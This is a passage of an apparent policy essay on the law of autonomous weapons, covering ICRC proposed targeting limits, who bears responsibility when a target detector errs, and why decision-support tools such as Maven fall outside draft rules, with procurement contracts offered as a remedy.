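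The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits on autonomous weapons. The first is a ban on those that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC's example of a target this would exclude is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying passengers.

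Under those limits, a drone could search by itself for a T-72, but not for a canvas-topped truck or for propane tanks at a petrol station. This would restrict armies considerably, since trucks and small groups of infantry are among the most common targets in Ukraine. The limits would not prevent every error, because a detector can still mistake a tractor for a tank, and civilians can be standing next to a real tank.

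### Who is responsible when a detector errs

Suppose a drone searching for military trucks destroys a van full of vegetables. The UN experts' December draft stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, because the law binds states and people. The detector therefore cannot be held responsible, but many people contributed to the mistake in this example. Labellers marked every pickup near the front as military, and developers tested the model only on footage from there. A commander accepted a low threshold, a planner drew the search area around a village, and a crew launched the drone.

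The duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol that contains it, but Sari describes the duty as customary law. The standard he cites, from the appeal judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, is what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available.

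Much therefore depends on what the commander knew. A commander who sent the detector over a town after being told that it wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in fifty could hardly claim that such errors were a surprise. If the developers supplied only the 99.7% precision they had measured at the front, the commander has a better defence, and investigators should look at the developers and whoever approved the model. Criminal courts would rarely convict them, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a badly designed test is usually the result of carelessness. The state can still owe compensation if its forces broke the law, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

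Some governments believe this leaves an accountability gap that only new rules can fill. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among those who thought existing law sufficient. The law seems to provide plenty of people to hold responsible, but proving what each of them did is harder. Investigators would need the model version, the threshold, the test results, the search area and, ideally, the frame in which the software chose the van. An army that keeps those records can find out whether the fault lay in the labels, the settings or the order. The removal of traceability from the UN text may therefore do more harm than any change to its wording on responsibility.

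### Software that never fires

Rules for autonomous weapons don't cover DELTA's detector or Maven's target lists, because neither engages targets. If an officer approves a list that is wrong, the resulting strike may use an ordinary guided bomb rather than an autonomous weapon.

The December draft called for states to prevent automation bias, provide understandable interfaces, train users and investigate incidents. These measures would suit an analyst using Maven at least as well as a crew whose drone flies without a communications link. But they applied only to lethal autonomous weapons, so a state could have followed the draft completely without changing anything about Maven.

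The definition could cover some of this software if governments read it broadly. Article 36 (2025) warned that the phrase "an integrated combination" might be read to mean that every function must be in one physical unit, when in practice the functions may be spread out. The June 2026 draft moved "integrated" so that it described the components, and Sari reads the definition as covering functions spread across several components. On that reading, if a detector in a headquarters sent coordinates straight to a gun that fired without anyone's approval, the detector and gun together would count as an autonomous weapon. They would not count if an officer had to approve each target, even if the officer did so very quickly.

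Decision-support software therefore needs its own rules. Besides the legal reviews that the ICRC wants and the guidelines in the draft US defence bill, governments could set conditions when they buy the software. At a briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented procurement as the stage when states specify how people and machines will work together. A contract could require the supplier to make the software record how analysts review detections. Unlike a treaty, a contract needs only two parties to agree, though either can also change or end it.

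The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also over contract terms of this kind, but here the supplier wanted the limits, which covered fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Many people would prefer a legislature to set such limits, rather than a company or a single department. Of the four systems in the table, the weapons restriction could have applied only to the drone that chooses its own target. It did not prevent the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven to help prepare strikes that a person then approved.
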